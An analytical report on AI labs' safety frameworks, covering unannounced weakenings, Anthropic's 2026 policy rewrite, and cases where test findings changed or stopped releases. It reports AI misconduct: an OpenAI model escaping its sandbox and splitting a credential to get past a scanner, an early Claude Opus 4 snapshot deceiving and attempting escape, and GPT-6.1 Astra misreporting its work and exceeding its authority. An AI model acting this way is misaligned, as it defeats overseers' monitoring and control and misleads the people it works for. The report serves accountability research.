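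| Partially announced | Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. It now does so at least every twelve. | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Silent | OpenAI used to promise continued access for outside researchers and governments. It now decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators. | Nothing in the twelve items of its change log |

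If a revision contains $M$ material changes, of which the lab partially announced $P$ and left $S$ silent, then

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The labs announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as unannounced, which gives 252/392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the changes the labs did not mention, which gives 118/392, or 30%. The strict rate fits a reader who relies on the lab's explanation, and the lenient rate fits a more diligent one, who would see Microsoft's remark about its "update cadence" and compare the old and new texts.

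xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them. It therefore has no rate, but its readers learn less than readers of any lab that has one.

Among the revisions with an explanation, the strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest to 86% for Microsoft's. Zhu argues that an explanation with more separate items omits less, and that its length in words matters little. The strict rate has a rank correlation of −0.58 with the number of items and −0.24 with the number of words. Zhu illustrates the argument with Microsoft, which published six items for 21 changes, and OpenAI, which published twelve for 42. This illustration is weak because both labs gave one item for every 3.5 changes, yet OpenAI's strict rate was far lower (57%). Across all eight revisions, the strict rate's correlation with items per change is only −0.13.

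Marked-up copies, which show every edit, work much better. Anthropic published one when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it shows all five material changes. A reader with only Anthropic's two written summaries would have wholly or partly missed two of them. Partly for this reason, Zhu proposes that the law require labs to list every material change. California already requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework, but this doesn't seem to have helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it.

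### Are labs quieter about weakening a promise?

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 (75%), the lab weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or to a section that doesn't bind the lab. When a change weakened a commitment in one way and strengthened it in another, Zhu counted it as weakened, but leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%.

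The 75% figure covers only changes to existing commitments. The labs also added 173 new ones, including 57 in Meta's 2026 revision. With these additions, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes.

Under the strict measure, labs failed to announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The same pattern appears within seven of the eight revisions that came with an explanation, although some of those contain only two or four strengthenings. A standard test gives a 2% probability of a gap this large arising by chance, but it treats every change as independent. Changes within one revision share a single explanation, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

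Under the lenient measure the gap almost disappears, with labs saying nothing at all about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. When they did mention a change, they described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu says that silence is a property of the public record and doesn't show that anybody meant to conceal anything.

These rates are only as reliable as the coding, and Zhu is the only human who has coded the data. A Claude model did the first pass and Claude models also did the checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers under study. After the checks turned up disagreements, Zhu re-examined 249 rows. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate therefore looks fairly solid, while the lenient one depends heavily on where the coder draws the line between a vague mention and none. Zhu has no equivalent data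 for safety standards in other industries, so neither rate has a baseline for comparison.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's revision had the most material changes and by far the longest explanation, at about 14,000 words. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. By Zhu's count, it weakened, removed or moved 56 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2, strengthened four, left nine without a material change, and added 26 new ones. Anthropic's explanation announced 28 of these 86 changes, partially announced 31 and left out 27, so the strict rate is 67% and the lenient rate 31%.

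The best-known change was to the pledge to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic said it would stop training a model that was becoming too capable for the company's security until the required protections were in place. Under version 3.0, it promises to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

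Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also had ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The second reason was political, as governments had acted slowly and public policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels on its own, and cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes its own top security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this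 would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report two justifications for this in their analysis for GovAI. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second is that the old policy created a bad incentive. A lab that must pause or pay for expensive safeguards when a model reaches a threshold has a reason not to declare that it has. If so, a strict rule about how to respond to a documented concern can make a lab less willing to document one.

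Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a public pledge would have brought heavy scrutiny, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk will have the same effect. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, and Anthropic had broadened that clause in version 2.0. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a pledge the company wouldn't keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits Anthropic for its honesty, but reads the new policy as basically the end of hard barriers to releasing a model.

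Anthropic's announcement may have been less open than this suggests. Zhu codes the end of the pledge to pause as announced, but Anthropic's post never uses the word "pause". As evidence, Zhu quotes a passage saying that the revised policy aims at "more realistic unilateral commitments". This is enough under Zhu's rules, since a statement about a whole class of commitments counts if the direction is clear. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gave the plainest account in a personal post. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", and he called the end of the implied pledge to pause the biggest change in the new version. Zhu doesn't count personal posts by employees. Somebody who read only the company's announcement could have missed the change that worried critics most, so the strict rate of 67% may be too favorable to Anthropic.

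Anthropic had already dropped part of the pledge in October 2024. In the first version, from 2023, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In the 2024 version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed the next tier of safeguards before they were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation at the time. Anthropic kept the narrower promise to pause training for security reasons for another 16 months.

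Some of the unannounced changes in version 3.0 make it harder to check whether Anthropic follows through. Anthropic had committed to keep a list of capabilities that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards, although it hadn't yet set thresholds for them. Such a list is close to a record of documented concerns. Version 3.0 drops this commitment, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention that.

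Anthropic also moved its plans for security audits into a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and worded them more generally. The old text described independent checks of the company's threat models and sample-based audits of whether its controls worked. In the new text, Anthropic says it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Outsiders can still ask whether those reviews took place, but they have much less detail to compare them with.

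Anthropic announced only part of a third change. Under version 2.2, one trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in methods. Anthropic now reports on risk every three to six months instead. It announced the new schedule but not the removal of the old trigger. A regular schedule may well be better for readers, but a model could now improve a great deal between reports without triggering the assessment that the old rule required.

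### Does anyone measure whether labs fix the problems they report?

Two indexes take a different approach by rating AI companies. One of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, is published annually and uses 100 indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use in society. The latest edition is from 2025. According to Zhu, the index shows that transparency improved at first and then declined. The index can show that a developer has stopped publishing information about its practices, but not whether those practices have changed.

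The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring what labs do. Its 33 indicators in six areas cover more than safety frameworks, which affects the ranking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, because Meta wrote more explicit commitments, while the Index puts Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI attributes such differences to the wider evidence other assessments use, such as safety research and model cards. But a company's overall grade doesn't show what happened to any particular problem.

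OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to avoid destructive actions, a fix that these studies could miss. Wang and colleagues check whether a company reports its safety evaluations, so OpenAI could have earned that point by publishing the problem without fixing it. SaferAI and Zhu both exclude system cards because a card describes what a lab did at one point in time, so neither the problem nor the fix would appear in their data.

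There doesn't seem to be a published study that counts how many of a lab's documented concerns it went on to fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers how independent bodies could assess labs' safety practices, and those assessments would give such a study better evidence. For now, the evidence on whether labs act on the risks they document comes from individual cases.

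## When has a recorded concern changed or stopped a release?

The clearest cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. In some, the lab fixed a model around the time of its launch, and in others it withheld one from the public or from its own staff. Both the concern and the action are on record in each case, but it is harder to tell whether the action worked and whether the concern prompted it.

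### The early version of Claude Opus 4

While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4, it contracted Apollo Research to look for signs that the model would deceive people or sabotage their work. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

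Anthropic released the finished model on 22 May 2025 and disclosed the advice in the system card. It says there that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, and it attributes most of it to the snapshot often obeying harmful system prompts (system prompts are the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts). While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing such prompts. It restored the dataset and, because it doubted that this was the sole cause, also made several other changes to its training.

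Anthropic describes the results but gives no rates. In one test, it asked the model to help sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, but the final model's compliance fell back to the "much lower baseline" of earlier Claude models.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own tests, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Anthropic's later pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) explains that it couldn't properly repeat Apollo's tests without Apollo, which hadn't shared their full details.

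The tests were also artificial. Most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some used toy company names, so Anthropic is right that they are weak evidence of the absolute level of risk. But running the same tests on the final model would still have shown how much its behaviour had changed. Without those results, this case gets the code "acted, by the lab's word only".

### The faults that governments found in ChatGPT agent

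On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Two government bodies tested it, one mostly before the launch and the other mostly after.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's products to develop biological weapons in May. Over the following months, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI repaired the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers that screen conversations. The institute then attacked the improved version. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and, in August, GPT-5.

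This is the only one of these cases in which an outside tester is known to have kept testing after the repairs. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past all of them, and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. However, OpenAI doesn't publish the attacks' success rate at the start or end of the process. The institute confirmed that it works with labs to find and fix weaknesses, but referred readers to the labs' own posts for details.

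The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT agent but did its main testing on the released product. It found two security faults that, combined with another kind of attack, could have let a skilled attacker take over a user's session. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the faults within one business day, but neither OpenAI nor CAISI has published the attack's success rate after the fix.

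NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the security improvements resulted from CAISI's work, so the tester's own side confirms the link between the concern and the action. Press coverage is less useful here. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's engineers first thought the faults were harmless, but OpenAI says CAISI first thought so.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) comes closest to giving a before-and-after figure. Experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote difficult prompts to draw out dangerous information. Without help from the other safeguards, the agent's underlying model answered 87.9% of them safely, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an older model. Because these are two different models, the comparison can't show what any particular fix achieved. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours attacking the agent and found three weaknesses that got past some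 layers of defence but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

### Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from general release

Both of those products went on sale, but in April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 7 April, attributes the decision largely to its skill at hacking. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

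Outsiders can check this action more easily than a change in training, since anyone can see whether a model is on general sale. It also doesn't need a re-test in the usual sense, because people without access can't misuse the model. But it is still uncertain whether the partners kept to their terms and Anthropic kept the model secure.

Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company therefore went beyond its own rules, though a critic could argue that those rules didn't cover the danger that worried it most. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. Anthropic says it considered their results in its overall risk assessment, but doesn't say whether they affected the decision.

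The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the card came out. Early signs during training had worried the company, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, its first such review. The model passed, but Anthropic describes several problematic actions by early internal versions and acknowledges that it found problems in its own safety processes after staff had started using the model.

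### OpenAI's pause of a model inside the company

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the company withdrew its own staff's access to a model. The model could work unsupervised for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one kept looking for a way out.

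During one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the exercise's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another exercise, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, put them back together when it needed them, and said in its comments that it was doing so to get round the scanner.

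OpenAI paused access and turned such failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI then restored limited access.

Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of the misbehaviour they caught. It also warns that the model may not misbehave the same way on every replay, so a small set could give a misleading result by chance.

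OpenAI describes some of the misses, so readers can judge for themselves whether they were "low severity". In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The harm was low in both cases partly because the attempts failed, and a stricter judge might have rated them by what the model was trying to do.

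OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is useful evidence from real work, but the company is reporting on itself, and the monitor that would detect a circumvention is one of the safeguards being tested.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October as the successor to a model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag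 Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when this could be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. It had become less likely to give up when a task got difficult. Jain described this as a trade-off, which is plausible because a model that persists through obstacles may also persist through those meant to stop it.

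Of these cases, this one has the most direct link between a test result and a release decision, but the least public documentation. OpenAI hasn't said what standard the model had to meet, how far it fell short, or whether anyone outside the company checked. Press reports disagree on how final the decision is. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) treats it as a cancellation, while the headline of Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* suggests the model may return. Without a release, OpenAI also lacks the main occasion for publishing a system card, although Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview without a general release.

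In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the public information doesn't show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted there, welcomed the decision to halt the rollout but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying problem in place. If OpenAI does bring the model back, evidence that the problem is fixed would therefore have to include results from tests that OpenAI hadn't used to fix it.

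### How good is the evidence?

| Case | Action and timing | Published figures on the result | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic changed the training before release in May 2025 | None, only a description | Apollo tested the snapshot but not the final model |
| ChatGPT agent, UK reports | OpenAI repaired safeguards from May 2025, before and after launch | None | The UK institute tested again after repairs |
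| ChatGPT agent, US reports | OpenAI fixed two faults after launch, within one business day | Attack success before the fix only | CAISI found the faults |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic withheld it from general release in April 2026 | Not needed to confirm the restriction | Several, with no stated role in the decision |
| Long-horizon model | OpenAI paused internal use, then restored limited access before July 2026 | None | None named |
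| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release in September | None | None named |

None of the labs published a rate for the same behaviour in the same system before and after its action. The UK institute's repeated attacks are the best evidence that a repair worked, although OpenAI reported the institute's verdict. The public can confirm the action taken on Mythos Preview. For Claude Opus 4, the long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra, the evidence is mostly the labs' own accounts, although an outsider had independently confirmed the problem in Opus 4.

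### Would the labs have acted anyway?

In all of these cases, the public learned of the concern only when the lab acted or afterwards, so the published document can't have caused the action. If documentation made a difference, it was an earlier record, such as a tester's private report or an internal test result.

CAISI's report very probably caused a repair. It described two specific faults, and OpenAI fixed them almost immediately. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to do so, since its customers' accounts were at risk, and it would presumably have fixed the faults whoever had reported them. But it needed the report to know what to fix.

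Apollo's influence on Claude Opus 4 is harder to establish, because Anthropic had already noticed the problem. Anthropic says in the pilot report that its own alignment evaluations affected how much safety-related training it used and how much that training emphasised sensitivity to system prompts. It also says that the model was still improving rapidly in this respect when training ended, so the final model might have been better than the snapshot even if Apollo had never tested it. Dated records of what Anthropic had planned to change before it received Apollo's report, and what it changed afterwards, would help to separate Apollo's influence from that of Anthropic's own work.

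OpenAI's pause of the long-horizon model seems to have gone against its immediate interests, but there was also a business reason for it. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that no law required the pause, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that it held back the company's own progress. However, the model had published research that OpenAI wanted kept on Slack, and other participants in the public contest copied the method, including an Anthropic model that an outside company was testing. Most companies would suspend a tool that gave their work to competitors, whatever they thought about AI safety.

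For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's footnote rules out the possibility that the company was simply following its policy, but other motives remain possible, including fear of legal liability, a shortage of computing capacity, and the publicity that comes from calling a model too dangerous to sell. There is no public evidence that any of these decided the matter. The safety explanation would be much stronger if a business plan from before the hacking tests showed a scheduled general release that Anthropic dropped after seeing the results.

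Outside pressure was greatest in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was under scrutiny for the behaviour of its experimental models, and earlier in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls for slower development. After an incident on 20 September involving a different model, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. If that halt covered GPT-6.1 Astra, the halt alone might have delayed an October release. A model that misreports its own work is a poor product, so OpenAI might also have held it back for commercial reasons alone.

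The most useful record would be a pass mark that OpenAI had set before the tests, along with the scores and the date of the recommendation to cancel. Earlier models' results on the same tests would also help. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models even though they went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did. It may have decided differently on GPT-6.1 Astra because that model's test results were much worse, or because pressure after a difficult summer had made the company stricter.

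### Why these cases can't give a rate

These cases don't show that labs usually act, because this section includes only cases where something happened to a model. In most of them, the public knows only because the lab disclosed it. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently faced criticism for late or missing model cards. If there had been a similar warning about one of their models, there might have been no card to publish it in.

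The selection can also hide successes. If Anthropic had noticed the missing dataset before sending the snapshot to Apollo, it might have fixed the problem within days and never mentioned it. Labs presumably catch many faults this way during training, but we can't tell how many from the public record.

A single card can support opposite impressions. Anthropic reports that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun escaping from the company's servers, it would generally continue the attempt. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic accepted the risk because it trusted its security and because the model rarely started such attempts. A reader who picked this concern instead of the one about harmful system prompts would see a lab releasing a model with a known problem.

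The ChatGPT agent card does give a total for one set of concerns. The biosafety experts made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that before deployment it dealt with each of the 16 by either patching it or deciding on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many it patched, so a reader can't calculate a repair rate even for this set.

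## Do labs do what their own safety rules require?

Anthropic's policy didn't require it to withhold Mythos Preview. A lab is easier to judge when a written rule sets out in advance what it must do. The simplest such rule is that a lab must publish a safety report when it releases a model.

### Publishing a report at release

In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. According to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised to publish this kind of information at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House promise covered major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which makes it hard to argue that the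 promise didn't apply.

A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published the card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. The spokesperson didn't say whether the British or American government had tested the model, although Google had promised in Seoul to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in its risk assessments.

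OpenAI had also been late that year. It published the card for Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no card and told reporters that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. When it updated its Preparedness Framework the same month, OpenAI said it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", and gave Deep Research as one example of when it had. The framework names o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but doesn't define the term, so OpenAI can decide for each new model whether the promise applies.

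OpenAI documented its main 2026 releases more promptly. The GPT-5.3-Codex card is dated 5 February, the same day as Fortune's (2026) report on the launch. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, with a link to the full card, on launch day, 3 September. It had first warned about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, almost four weeks earlier, which is more notice than the rule requires.

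Compliance is harder to judge when a lab updates a model between releases. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published any new evaluations. Gallagher, writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations.

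A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that model. But Google's rule depends on how much performance improved, so it could apply whichever model Deep Think was using. If the second answer is right, Google may have done the required tests without publishing them.

### What the rules required for GPT-5.3-Codex

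The GPT-5.3-Codex card was on time, but the Midas Project used its contents to make a more serious complaint, alleging that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required. The allegation mattered legally because a California law has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026.

OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. For that level, the OpenAI framework lists four safeguard guidelines.

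| Guideline at High | What OpenAI reported in February |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet the High standard | A brief general description |
| Safeguards against misuse for external deployment | Refusal training, monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks, with test results |
| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring that OpenAI itself considered inadequate for this purpose |
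| Contributions to cyberdefence | An access programme for defenders and a free security tool for selected open-source projects |

There is little documentation for the first row. The security passage refers to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025, so OpenAI seems to have reused text from an older card.

The dispute was about the safeguards in the third row, which are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

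OpenAI's framework lists the threshold, the risk and the safeguards in neighbouring columns. The condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, which describes a model that gets past sandboxes and monitoring, but not in the safeguards column. OpenAI's reading makes some sense as an account of the rule's purpose, because a lab has less need to guard against a danger that requires an ability the model lacks.

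A second table in the framework, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, has a row for long-range autonomy. That row calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this applies to GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI could answer that the row covers only models with long-range autonomy, and that the report is listed under "Potential response" rather than as a requirement.

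An appendix is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists claims a lab can make to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model, and the first is that the model lacks autonomous capability. That claim would be useless if, as OpenAI says, the requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy. The appendix makes more sense if every model at High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards and a lab can meet the requirement by showing that its model lacks autonomy. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it isn't conclusive, but the text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's.

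The readings also differ in what OpenAI has to prove. Under the appendix, it would have to show through tests that the model can't act autonomously. In the card, OpenAI says only that it does "not yet have evidence" of the necessary autonomy.

### Did the model lack autonomy?

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, but the card contains neither the model's score on that test nor a pass mark. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

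Other results in the card are mixed. The US government's testers at CAISI found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, and the testers had to restart it.

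Under OpenAI's strict definition, a model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out a sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including by deceiving people if necessary. Working for many hours doesn't prove that a model can do this. But OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity, and one way to reach High is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model that could automate such operations would meet much of the definition of long-range autonomy.

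OpenAI treated similar uncertainty in two ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution because it couldn't rule out High capability, but it concluded that the safeguards against misalignment weren't necessary even though it couldn't properly measure autonomy.

Apollo Research found the model much better at sabotage than its predecessors when told to attempt it, and noted that this may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. These were short tasks in a sandbox, and Apollo found that the model rarely acted covertly. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use also suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, but OpenAI conceded that this monitoring reviewed actions only after the fact and wouldn't be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

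In a note in the card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework. But OpenAI had already forecast in its November 2025 card that a model would soon reach High. The clarification would have been far more credible if OpenAI had published it then, more than two months before relying on it.

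This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI broke the law. The California Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In a table of concerns, the risk from internal deployment would count as "deferred", because OpenAI promised better monitoring and better tests of autonomy.

### Had OpenAI's models already reached Critical?

The question came up again in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during a test. Nolan reported in Fortune that month that Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin both thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level. Johnston also pointed out that the models had worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could no longer use a lack of autonomy to explain missing safeguards.

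A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. This is hard to establish from one break-in, and Johnston acknowledged that the exploits might not have been severe enough. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. The incident fits the second better, but the framework sets no threshold for how novel the attack or how well protected the target has to be.

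OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold, and promised a technical report instead. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High. These may include the unreleased model, but OpenAI doesn't name it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had argued that if the incident didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works.

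In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had not taken part in the break-in. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence that Astra could find and exploit serious flaws. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical without saying how many systems count as "many", or whether the flaws covered every level of severity. It seems to have read the vague wording cautiously this time.

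### Did OpenAI halt development?

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's posts describe most of the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | Development |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Not yet stated | Two-week pause in some frontier training, including some for Astra |
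| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Pause for Astra work that didn't meet the new security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Some Astra training continued, while many other tasks and the largest planned run were on hold |
| 28 August | No new statement | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Critical | Release |

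OpenAI slowed down considerably. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay to the company's research. But OpenAI never reported completely halting Astra's development, and it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it declared the model Critical.

Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, OpenAI could say that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the standard used for High in February, OpenAI should have stopped on 7 August unless it had already specified the safeguards. A separate passage in the framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and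 OpenAI introduced some immediately.

The exit condition is weak because, read literally, it requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards before it resumes work, but not to have built or tested them. A different passage does require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework's detailed examples are for High, and OpenAI hasn't published an equivalent set for Critical that outsiders could compare with its new controls. The record therefore shows a partial pause and a long list of new protections, but not whether or when OpenAI met the condition for continuing.

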